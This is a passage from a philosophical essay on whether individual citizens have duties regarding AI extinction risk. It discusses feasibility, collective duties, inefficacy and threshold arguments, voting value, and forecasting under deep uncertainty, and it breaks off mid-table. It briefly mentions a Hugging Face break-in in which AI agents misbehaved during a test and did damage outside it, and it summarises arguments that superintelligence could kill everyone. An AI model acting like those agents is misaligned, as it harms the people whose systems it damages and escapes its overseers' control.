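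In the case of AI, this distinguishes what people cannot do from what they will not do. If Anthropic decided to stop training stronger models, it would almost certainly succeed, so it cannot say that stopping is beyond its power. It can say that its rivals would continue, which affects whether stopping would make anyone safer. Congress could pass a law limiting the training of dangerous models if enough members chose to. The same law is much less feasible for the reporter, because passing it depends on hundreds of people she does not control.

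But Lawford-Smith's formula does not measure how much difference an action makes. Suppose such a law has a 30% chance of passing whether or not the reporter phones. The probability that it passes given her call is then 30%, even though her call does not raise its chances. So feasibility can show that an outcome is worth aiming at without showing that she in particular should aim at it.

What counts as an ability is also unsettled. Silva objects that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith offer no analysis of it. This matters for alignment because experts disagree about whether the obstacle is closer to a missing invention or to a law of nature. If aligning a superintelligence were impossible in principle, nobody could have a duty to do it, but the reasons for not building one would be even stronger.

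### Duties to make more things possible

Gilabert thinks that because soft constraints can change, people have dynamic duties, which are duties to make possible later what they cannot achieve now. Suppose we are at P and can move directly to either Q or S. S is better in itself, but the best situation, R, can be reached only from Q. Someone who looks only one step ahead will choose S, but the chance of reaching R later may be a reason to choose Q. His historical example is the workers who first campaigned for the vote and then used it to win limits on working hours and a minimum wage.

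The tools for slowing AI development that AI employees asked for in July fit this pattern well. They would not slow anything by themselves, but a government that had them could later agree to a slowdown and check that others were complying. By comparison, voluntary promises might make people a little safer this year without making anyone better able to act next year.

Gilabert warns that people may get stuck at Q, that Q may lead to a catastrophe rather than to R, and that it may violate some people's rights for the sake of others. A further difficulty, peculiar to AI, is that there may be too little time. Winning the vote took workers generations, whereas Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade. If he is right, a plan that starts with ten years of building institutions would finish too late. Gilabert does suggest paying particular attention to crises, because people are then more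 willing to consider deep changes. September 2026 was such a moment, although the response in Congress showed that lawmakers could be willing to consider a change and still be far from making it.

He also classes ignorance as a soft constraint that people may have a dynamic duty to overcome. When nobody knows the answer, people's first duty may be to look for it. Few citizens can do alignment research, but the rest can learn enough to tell a serious proposal from a foolish one, and they can support public spending on the research.

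When nobody can act alone, the other obvious thing to do is organise. Stephanie Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, holds that only moral agents can have duties, which rules out groups without enough structure. If only an organised group could do what is needed and no such group exists, each individual may have a collectivisation duty, a duty to take steps towards forming one. Once formed, the group has the duty to act. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, disagrees that a group needs a way of making decisions before it can have duties. The disagreement makes little practical difference to the teenager under the tree. She should try to talk the others into holding the ladder, whether the obligation to save the cat already belongs to the group or will belong to it only once they agree.

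The group needed to govern AI domestically already exists. Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, uses the United Kingdom as an example of a collective, because it has procedures for making decisions and assigning people roles in carrying them out, and because its members can contribute through votes and petitions. When a collective has a duty, its members have membership duties to use their roles to get it to do what it should. An American who phones Congress about AI is doing this. The world's states do not form a collective. Collins calls such a group a combination, and thinks its members have duties to respond to one another with the shared outcome in view. The American government may therefore have a duty to other countries to try to reach an agreement, and American citizens may have a duty to press for that too.

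Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking which principles would protect people in a world where many will ignore them. She considers harms that arise when many uncoordinated acts add up, and argues that those who contribute to such harms should work towards governing bodies that can prevent them reliably and fairly. Her argument fits AI companies and their investors better than the reporter, who contributes very little. But her reason for preferring government to voluntary restraint applies especially to AI, since a single developer who ignores a voluntary limit could cause the harm that all the others had avoided.

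### Not building it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are among the most pessimistic about closing the technical gap. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Yet they think people can still prevent this, because refraining from building something requires no scientific discovery. They want governments to agree on an international ban, and they find hope in the fact that humanity has so far avoided nuclear war. If they are right, the main thing missing is political will.

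This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the technical gap settles the matter. But although humanity can refrain, in the sense that every developer could stop, it does not follow that anyone could make them all stop. In Lawford-Smith's example, a vineyard's grapes will soon go bad, and a fruit-pickers' union could pick them in time. If only one picker is willing and everyone else nearby refuses, saving the crop isn't feasible, although there are enough people to do it. For the same reason, she resists calling an end to global poverty feasible merely because every country could do its part. A worldwide halt to superintelligence is also possible, but no existing agent can yet bring it about.

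Individual states, however, are agents, and each can forbid the work on its own territory. The American government could stop OpenAI and Anthropic without another country's permission, though it is reluctant to. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the gap is political, but it doesn't show how wide the gap is.

A ban also has to last. Gilabert distinguishes whether people can reach an arrangement from whether they can keep it, and keeping it may be harder here. Unlike a cat rescue, which has to succeed only once, a ban on building dangerous systems has to hold every year. Cheaper chips and better training methods would make cheating easier over time. A delay of a few years is therefore more feasible than a permanent ban, but worth much less unless researchers use the time well.

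### What counts as trying

If you have to draw the jack of hearts from a deck, you know how to try, because you only have to pick a card. With AI, it may be unclear what would count as trying. Suppose you find a poisoned stranger beside a shelf of unlabelled bottles, one of which may hold the antidote while others may hold more poison. You have no duty to pour a random bottle down his throat, and doing so would probably be wrong. But you should still call for help and look for the missing labels. A duty to try requires only acts that there is some reason to think will help.

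Björnsson uses an example to make the same point about joining in. Two people are trying to save a drowning man, and you are too weak a swimmer to improve his chances. Nearby, another swimmer is about to reach the shore by himself, and you could make his last few metres slightly easier. Björnsson thinks you should help the swimmer. Joining the rescue would not help the drowning man, so the importance of his life gives you no reason to join. A citizen who signs every petition about AI without asking what any of them would achieve may be making the same mistake.

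This would leave the duty empty only if a complete solution were the only goal worth pursuing. According to Björnsson, people facing a large problem ordinarily look for ways to deal with it, judge how likely each is to work, and adjust their goal accordingly before asking what they themselves can contribute. For AI, the goal could be to reduce the risk rather than remove it. Suppose that Hubinger's 10% is right and that a law would lower the probability of extinction to 9%. The law wouldn't solve the problem, but with eight billion people alive it would save 80 million lives in expectation.

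Someone who has no idea whether any available measure would raise or lower the risk gets no guidance from this sum and is left with only the duty to inquire. The reporter would not have even that duty if nothing she could reasonably learn would change what she does. But while legislators are discussing specific proposals and experts are publishing arguments about them, she could learn something that would.

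### When people will not do their part

Philosophers have a standard example for cases in which someone could do the best thing but won't. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find a slightly less suitable reviewer who will write the review.

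Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted. Actualism has the awkward consequence that an unreliable professor has fewer obligations than a reliable one, which seems to excuse people because of their own faults. Possibilism is awkward too, because it implies that he ought to accept even though the editor will then get no review.

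Gilabert discusses a similar case. Celeste, a gifted party leader, could do more for justice than her likely successor, Delia. But after many years in power, Celeste is more likely than Delia to become corrupt, and so will probably do less. Gilabert thinks there is something troubling about Celeste predicting her own failure as if she had no control over it, and something irresponsible about her ignoring the prediction. He does not settle whether she should step down. He insists, though, that stepping down would not end her responsibility, because she could still work on her own weaknesses and help change the party's rules to discourage corruption.

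A citizen can face this problem on a small scale. Suppose the reporter could run a local campaign on AI but knows that she abandons such projects after a month, while a more dependable neighbour is also willing to run it. An actualist would tell her to leave it to the neighbour, and that seems right, provided that she does something else that she will finish. The problem hardly arises with a phone call, because she can finish it before her resolve weakens.

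The dispute between possibilists and actualists is about a person's own future failures, so it does not directly settle what she should do when other people will not cooperate. Even a possibilist can treat Congress's likely behaviour as a fact she has to work with. But the dispute does apply to what countries ought to do together. The best course may be for the United States and China to sign a strict treaty and keep to it. If they would sign and then cheat, they might end up less safe than under a looser agreement that both would respect. In that case, a possibilist about the two countries would recommend the strict treaty, and an actualist would recommend the looser one. A citizen deciding what to support has to think like the actualist, since she cannot make either government keep its word.

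A citizen should not wait until everyone is ready to cooperate before doing anything. In a version of Cullity's lifeboat example, many people are drowning and there are enough willing rowers for only one boat. A bystander should still join its crew, even though that boat cannot save everyone. AI risk is different because one reckless developer anywhere might be enough to kill everybody, whereas each lifeboat saves some people whatever the others do. Partial cooperation on AI can therefore fail completely. It can still lower the probability of disaster by reducing the number of developers taking the risk or by giving researchers more time, unless it puts a more careless developer in the lead.

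### Being ready before knowing what to do

A citizen who is unsure which acts would help might prepare instead. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended this in *Call to vigilance* (2021), which ended a series of essays arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history. He thought there were too many open questions about which actions would help and which would do harm to end with the usual call to action. Instead, he asked readers to take whatever steps were robustly good and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time came. They could learn about AI and relevant policy, move their careers in a useful direction, and get to know others with the same concern. He also asked them to fill in a form so that people looking for particular skills could find them.

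Vigilance is more demanding than waiting, since it takes time and can change a career. It resembles a dynamic duty, except that Gilabert wants people to change their circumstances, while Karnofsky mainly wants them to be ready when circumstances change. Karnofsky's own career is one example of what readiness can lead to. The notes to the podcast *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* describe him as working at Anthropic on its policy for managing the dangers of more capable models. People who think Anthropic should not be developing such models at all will doubt that his career supports his advice.

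The position's weakness is that it gives no way to tell when to stop preparing. A person could stay vigilant for decades and never act, much as someone with Young's forward-looking responsibility could put it off forever. The position is also more useful to a young engineer choosing a career than to an arts reporter who plans to stay one.

Patience was easier to defend in 2021, when Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change civilisation fundamentally) at a little over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Hubinger's 10% is for extinction, over roughly the same period as Karnofsky's first figure. Hubinger's personal estimate does not refute Karnofsky's, but a reader who takes it seriously can no longer assume there are decades to prepare.

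There is also more to act on now. If Amodei is right that a delay would be far more useful now than in 2023, Karnofsky's advice was sound when he gave it but is less so today. It is still unclear which measures help, and a citizen who cannot tell whether slowing American companies would make the world safer has good reason to keep learning before she campaigns for it. But if someone has studied a proposal, thinks it is sound and has a representative who may soon vote on it, they are already in the position Karnofsky asked people to prepare for.

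## Whether one person's act makes any difference

Even if Congress is considering a sound proposal, the arts reporter may think her representative will vote the same way whether or not she calls. This is the inefficacy problem, which asks why anyone should contribute to a joint effort when their own act seems to make no difference. Julia Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that the problem arises for activism as well as for driving, because it is hard to believe that one more signature or protester will change a government's decision.

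The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Ten thousand people lie in a desert, suffering from thirst. Ten thousand others each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will be driven into the desert, where the water will be shared equally. If everyone pours, each sufferer gets a pint. But a single pint gives each sufferer only about a drop, and nobody can feel the difference that one drop makes. Each donor can therefore conclude that her own pint would relieve no one. If all the donors reason this way, the sufferers get no water.

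Some versions of this reasoning are confused. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Nikhil Venkatesh (2023) mentions the thought that a problem will still exist whatever I do. That may be true, but I might still make the problem less severe. Someone who pays for a poor child's schooling barely reduces global poverty but may transform the child's life. The reporter's difficulty is harder to answer, because her call does not make anyone even a little safer by itself. If it achieves anything, it does so by helping to change somebody's decision.

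### Thresholds

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that acts of this kind do matter, because each has a small chance of making a large difference. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in batches, but the argument works equally well for letters. Suppose a lawmaker takes one step towards supporting an AI law at every 500th letter. The first 499 letters change nothing and the 500th produces a whole step, which is as much as 500 letters achieve together. A writer who has no idea how many other people are writing has a 1 in 500 chance that hers will be the letter that triggers a step. The expected effect of her letter is therefore:

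1/500 × 500 letters' worth = 1 letter's worth

Almost every letter has no effect, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will. So each writer has as much reason to write as she would if every letter shifted the lawmaker's position slightly. We already reason this way about dangerous acts. Firing a revolver at someone is wrong even when only one chamber is loaded and the shot will probably do no harm.

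In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Mark Budolfson (2018) replies that we can know that a threshold exists without knowing the chance of reaching it. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print more only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this can see that buying a shirt has practically no chance of causing Richard to print another one.

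The same can happen with letters. Suppose the writer knows that the total will fall between 5,100 and 5,400, and the lawmaker takes a step at 5,000 letters and another at 5,500, both outside that range. The writer's letter has no chance of triggering a step, so its expected effect is zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains reliably contain this kind of slack, which he calls buffers, and that it absorbs the effect of what a single shopper does.

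In *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), Yoaav Isaacs, Adam Lerner and Jeffrey Sanford Russell accept the T-shirt example but deny that it is typical. They argue that shoppers seldom know enough for a buffer to make their purchases pointless. If the writer's letter is equally likely to bring the total to any number from 5,001 to 10,000, ten of those 5,000 numbers trigger a step, so her chance of triggering one is again 1 in 500. Information can also raise the chance. If she knows that her letter will bring the total to between 5,451 and 5,550, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the 5,500th, and its expected effect is five letters' worth.

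Isaacs and colleagues also answer the worry that a small signal gets lost in a large organisation. Suppose shops send their orders by carrier pigeon and only one pigeon in ten arrives. One purchase then has a tenth of its usual effect, but so do a million purchases. If careless interns lose nine letters out of ten, a mass campaign loses the same proportion of its effect as a single letter. So anyone who thinks that large campaigns work cannot dismiss a single letter just because it might get lost.

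The argument that one purchase can make a difference starts from evidence that large numbers of purchases do. One estimate is that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. Applying the argument to politics would require separate evidence that thousands of extra letters change what lawmakers do, such as field experiments in which citizens contact legislators.

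### Which case a campaign resembles

A campaign is most like Kagan's example when the issue is new, the lawmaker is undecided and nobody can predict how many people will write. These conditions held for AI in September 2026. After Coxon's warning, no congressional office could have predicted to within a few hundred how many calls it would get.

Budolfson's example is a better guide when the lawmaker's position is firm and the number of letters is steady. A member who has promised party leaders to oppose every AI bill may have a threshold far above the number of letters the campaign could produce. If the leaders refuse to schedule a vote, winning over one more member may have no effect either. When an organisation's supporters send the same form letter each month, the office can predict the number and has already taken it into account.

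The reporter will rarely know the running total, but she can often find out in a few minutes whether her representative is undecided. Even if the outlook is bad, she should hesitate to put her chance of making a difference at exactly zero. Suppose she is 90% sure that no threshold is within reach and thinks there is a 10% chance that she is in Kagan's situation. Her letter's expected effect is then a tenth of what it would be if she were certain she was in that situation. Whether that justifies ten minutes of her time depends on how much is at stake.

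### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky doubts that thresholds can solve the problem in every case. In the desert, no particular drop seems to turn severe thirst into mild thirst. Her opponents reply that if no single drop ever made a difference, ten thousand drops could not make one either, and they obviously do. This is a form of the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how a heap of sand can stop being a heap when someone removes one grain at a time. According to Venkatesh, Nefsky answers that everyone has to deal with the paradox, so her opponents cannot use it to refute her view.

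Her own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, James Fanciullo states her exact condition. Suppose that pouring in a pint could be part of what causes the relief of the thirsty. Then it can help if and only if, when the donor pours, the thirsty might go without relief at least partly because too few people pour. Relief must also be possible, since nobody can help to bring about something that is certain not to happen.

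The condition is meant to exclude superfluous acts. In one of Nefsky's examples, a driver finds that someone has already paid her parking meter until six o'clock. She adds more coins, although she knows that parking is free after six. The police see time on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the reason, but she was never in danger of getting a ticket for lack of coins. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) gives another example, in which passengers bail out a sinking ship with buckets although infallible pumps are about to start.

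A letter supporting a bill that is already certain to pass is like the extra coins. If the bill might fail for lack of public support, a letter can help on Nefsky's account, even if the reporter is sure that no single letter will decide the outcome. Her account does not show that a letter can help when its writer knows the total will stay between 5,100 and 5,400, because then the next step is certain not to happen.

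Fanciullo objects that help of this kind has no point. Suppose you have a pint of water to give, and the only other source is a machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. The thirsty may go without relief because there is too little water, so Nefsky's condition seems to hold. Yet adding your pint looks useless, because nobody will notice it if the machine releases its water, and it will relieve no one if the machine doesn't.

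Nefsky could reply that her condition concerns too few acts, and that a machine does not act. So Fanciullo changes the example to 9,999 machines, each as likely as a human donor to release one pint. If you had a reason to pour when the others were people, it would be strange to lose it when machines take their place. He concludes that if we have a reason to contribute in Parfit's case, it cannot be the one Nefsky identifies. Asker adds that Nefsky's view fails the tests she sets for rival theories, including that the reason must be strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience.

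The objection is hard to answer for water, where the sufferers will feel exactly the same with or without the extra drop. The reporter can avoid most of this dispute because legislation has thresholds. A lawmaker's concern about AI may grow gradually, but each vote is a yes or a no, and a bill either has a majority or does not. Somewhere between no letters and a million, the result changes.

### Whether the problem rests on mistakes

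Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, thinks there is no real problem here. His blog post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) traces the apparent problem to five errors, any of which a letter-writer could make. She might treat a 1 in 500 chance as zero. She might say that the lawmaker ignores small changes in the volume of mail, forgetting that enough small changes add up to a large one. Or she might notice that the first letter has no effect and assume the same is true of the 500th.

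The remaining two errors are subtler. One is to assume that a vague word must describe a vague fact. "Public concern" has no sharp boundary, but the number of letters on a desk is definite. The other is to assume that if nobody can predict something, it is not settled. There can still be one letter that changes the lawmaker's mind, even if nobody could say beforehand which one because it may depend on her mood and the morning's news.

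These are real mistakes, and people who call political action pointless often make the first. But Budolfson's writer makes none of them. She knows where the thresholds are and that the total will not reach one. In an earlier post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell responds to buffers by asking how many extra people it would take to get past them. He thinks the best arguments against acting alone apply equally to acting together. If he is right, what each person should do does not conflict with what the group should do.

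That is right when the buffer is so large that breaching it would not be worth the group's effort. It seems wrong about the letters. Another 400 writers would be certain to bring the total to 5,500 and win a step worth 500. The group therefore has good reason to write, although each member has none if she assumes the others will not. The forecast that the total will not pass 5,400 is correct only if nobody recruits those 400 people. So a citizen who finds that her own letter is useless may still have a reason to recruit others, or to find out whether someone is already doing so.

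### When someone else would do it anyway

Venkatesh argues that even if every small contribution has some chance of mattering, a person's choice can still make no difference in cases of pre-emption, where an act has a large effect but someone else would have done much the same thing otherwise. His example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's story about George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, another chemist will take the job. The research matters a great deal, but George's refusal prevents none of it if the other chemist would do it just as well. Multiplying a small probability by a large benefit does not help here, because his refusal has no chance of stopping the work.

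An engineer with an offer from an AI company may reason, as George might, that someone else will take the job anyway. Coxon says the people already working at Anthropic reason this way too. Whether this excuse holds depends on the facts. If the company can't quickly find an equally good engineer, it loses some time when one refuses. But Venkatesh notes that George's replacement might do more dangerous work than George would, as happens in Williams's original story, and this could offset the chance that the job goes unfilled.

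Pre-emption is much less of a problem for letters. Nobody writes an extra letter to Congress because the reporter decides not to. The problem can still arise where places are limited. If her newspaper prints only one article on AI each week, hers may displace another just as good, and a campaign that stops collecting signatures at 10,000 will reach its target without her. Anthropic could hire another researcher after Coxon left, but a replacement would not have published his warning.

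Pre-emption can also weaken the effect of a letter that helps persuade Congress to restrict American AI developers, because foreign developers may do the forbidden work instead. Venkatesh finds a similar pattern in the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treats its workers better loses business to a harsher rival. A national law solves this problem among the manufacturers it covers, but they still face competition from abroad.

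### The chance of deciding an election

Voting allows a fuller calculation, because everyone knows where the threshold is and pollsters publish forecasts. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009), Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin used state forecasts from a week before polling day to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they took the probability that a candidate would need that state to win, and multiplied it by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter.

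The value of voting also depends on how much better one candidate would be. For a voter who cares about everyone equally, it is:

expected value = chance of deciding × benefit per person × people affected − cost of voting

The United States had roughly 300 million people in 2008. If voting takes an hour that the voter values at $20, the formula gives these results:

| Assumed benefit per person | Vote in one of the four closest states | Average vote |
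|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | −$17 | −$19.50 |
| $1 | +$10 | −$15 |
| $10 | +$280 | +$30 |
| $500 | +$14,980 | +$2,480 |

Nearly all of this value goes to other people. Even if the benefit is $500 per person, a selfish voter in New Mexico could expect to gain only a two-hundredth of a cent from voting. Voting is therefore more like giving to charity than buying a lottery ticket.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed benefit, which polls can't measure. Zach Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, suggests one way to arrive at $500. The federal government raises about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a president who spent it 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 to each citizen. But voters may be wrong about which candidate that is. If a voter thinks there is a 60% chance that her candidate is better by $500 and a 40% chance that he is worse by the same amount, she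 should count the benefit as $100. If she is only 51% sure, she should count it as $10. If she can't tell, the benefit is zero and she loses an hour. A citizen who votes on AI policy also has to judge how likely she is to be right about which candidate is better. If both candidates have the same AI policy, it gives her no reason to choose between them.

Barnett also offers an argument that does not depend on any particular forecast. He needs two conditions. The average benefit per citizen must be more than twice the cost of voting, and the chance of casting the decisive vote must be at least one divided by the number of citizens. With b for the benefit per citizen, N for the number of citizens and c for the cost, the expected benefit is then at least:

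½ × b × N × 1/N = ½b, which is greater than c

The factor of one half is there because a tie-breaking vote only raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Including it would at most halve the benefits used in the table. The number of citizens cancels out, because a larger country makes each vote less likely to decide the election but gives more people a stake in the result. Barnett argues that the second condition follows from two modest assumptions as long as each candidate has at least a 10% chance of winning. The 2008 average chance of 1 in 60 million meets the second condition, since it is five times as high as 1 in 300 million.

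Brennan, a critic of the duty to vote, reaches a very different figure. Barnett quotes his example of a candidate whose victory is worth $33 billion, in an election with about 122 million voters, each of whom has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. The expected value of a vote for her is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, which is effectively zero.

The figure is so small because the calculation treats voters as independent tosses of a coin whose bias we know exactly. The candidate's expected lead is then about 1.2 million votes, and chance typically moves it by only about 11,000, so a tie is practically impossible. The case is like Richard's T-shirt business, and it assumes knowledge that no pollster has. If her share of the vote could instead be anything from 48% to 53%, with each total equally likely, the chance of an exact tie would be about 1 in 6 million. A vote would then be worth about $5,400, or half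 that if we count a tie as Barnett does.

When people know who will win, the sceptics are right. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of casting the decisive vote cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. But Gelman accepts that in California, with 15 to 20 million voters, the chance of a tie in a presidential race is far below 1 in 20 million. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), a post on the blog 200 Proof Liberals, adds that a voter could decide her state and still not decide the presidency, because the winner might not need that state. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem* (Liron and Enoch, 2023) concludes that Barnett's reasoning may apply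 to far fewer real elections than he suggests.

Recounts and court challenges barely change the value of a single vote in a large election. Some people argue that no single vote could ever decide such an election, because a very close result goes to recounts and the courts. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, for example, Al Franken trailed by 215 votes in the first count and eventually won by 312, out of about 2.8 million. But a vote can still change a candidate's chance of winning. Suppose that chance rises steadily from zero to one as her margin improves by 1,000 votes. The result is about 1,000 times more likely to fall somewhere in that range than to be an exact tie, but each vote within it changes her chance by only a thousandth, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

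### Phone calls and groups

The same formula applies to a phone call, with the chance of changing a law in place of the chance of deciding an election. Suppose the call takes ten minutes that the reporter values at $5, and the law would benefit each of about 340 million Americans by $10. The call is worth making if its chance of getting the law passed is better than 1 in 680 million. If it has a 1 in 500 chance of moving her representative a step, and that step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the bill becomes law, its overall chance is 1 in 5 million.

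These numbers are invented, but the call could be a hundred times less influential and still be worth ten minutes. The assumption that the law would do any good matters more, since if it wouldn't, even a call certain to succeed would not be worth making. If the reporter replaces the $10 with a reduction in the risk of extinction, almost any chance of success will seem to justify the call, but many philosophers distrust conclusions that rest on a tiny probability of affecting vast stakes.

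The formula also makes it hard to tell when she has done enough. Nefsky compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If the two trips produce the same emissions and the same pleasure, their expected values are equal, so under the formula either both trips are wrong or neither is. Most of us would judge the two drivers differently. Similarly, someone who has already called Congress fifty times seems freer to skip the next call than someone who has never called, even if the two calls would have the same effect.

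Under the formula, a voter in a safe state has little reason to vote in the presidential race, though she may have a close local race on the same ballot. Budolfson argues in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that voters are also connected to results in a different way, because together they are the main cause of who wins. Shoppers, he says, are not the main cause of how factory farms treat animals, since Australians buy meat much as Americans do but their farms generally treat animals better. On this view, someone who helps to elect a reckless candidate shares in causing the result even if the candidate wins by a million votes. That is a reason to vote carefully, but less clearly a reason to vote at all.

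Parfit suggested that an act can be right because it is one of a set of acts that together benefit people. On a view like this, the reporter should join a campaign because the group makes a difference, even if she doesn't. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that contributes nothing should count as part of the set. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she considers the reply that people count as members of the group because they intend to do their part. If pouring in a pint of water is useless, it is hard to see how it could be doing one's part in relieving thirst. If doing one's part only means showing solidarity, a donor could do it by holding up a banner instead of giving water.

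So the reporter needs some reason to think the group can do more with her than without her. Often it can, because organised people can find things out and act on them together. Suppose the group learns that one lawmaker is on course to receive 5,400 letters while another's total has stalled at 5,480. It can then ask twenty members to write to the second, whereas a lone writer who didn't know this might waste her letter on the first.

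## Choosing when the effects cannot be predicted

The arts reporter can't look up whether the law she may support would make anyone safer. She can't avoid this uncertainty by not calling, because that is also a choice with unknown effects.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In decision theory, a choice involves risk when people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A roulette player knows the odds exactly. An insurer cannot predict whether a particular driver will crash, but has good records of how often similar drivers do. Under deep uncertainty, people have no probabilities they can agree on or justify.

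In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. The head of an AI company who is about to release a more powerful model faces a similar choice, but nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe.

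Engineers who assess a nuclear reactor can draw a tree of the failures that might damage its core and put a probability on each branch. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts disagree about both the structure of such a tree for AI and the probabilities on it. Some harms may be missing from every such tree. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters separately put a probability and a price on each. This would produce a longer and better argued list of catastrophes, but nobody could tell how many were still missing.

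Even the figures people quote are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Some people count only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, so two researchers who both say 10% may be estimating the probability of different outcomes.

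### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing that has happened resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork.

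Guesses about the risk vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph of the results.

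A good track record would not show whom to trust, because it is weak evidence of how well someone judges very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better. The second forecaster could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

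Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to use numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, speak of policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will disagree about what "negligible" means. Hickman also thinks it is useful to watch estimates change. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

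The Ukrainian example does not answer the objection, since history contains many invasions and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. Another of Hickman's examples supports her case better, but only because it contains a mistake. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the original figure was at least ten times too low. Nobody could have noticed this inconsistency if the person had only said "very unlikely".

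Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They hold that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't mind private decision-makers using forecasts. The reporter can therefore rely on her own estimate when deciding how to spend ten minutes, but if she asks the government to restrict what other people may build, she owes those people a reason that doesn't depend on her estimate.

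One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They reply in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for a free society, but it gives no information about how dangerous AI is.

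In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. An asteroid called YR4 posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a badly misaligned system would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The Hugging Face break-in fits this expectation only partly, because the agents misbehaved during a test but did the damage outside it.

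### Three rules and one table

A citizen who accepts that the probabilities are unreliable still has to decide what to support. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules can disagree even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose there are three possible states of the world:

- A: the danger is real, and national rules reduce it.
- B: the danger is real, and national rules shift development to less careful hands.
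- C: the danger is small.

A country can do nothing, adopt measures it could easily reverse, or halt the most advanced AI development immediately. The numbers below are invented. Zero is the best result, and more negative numbers are worse.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
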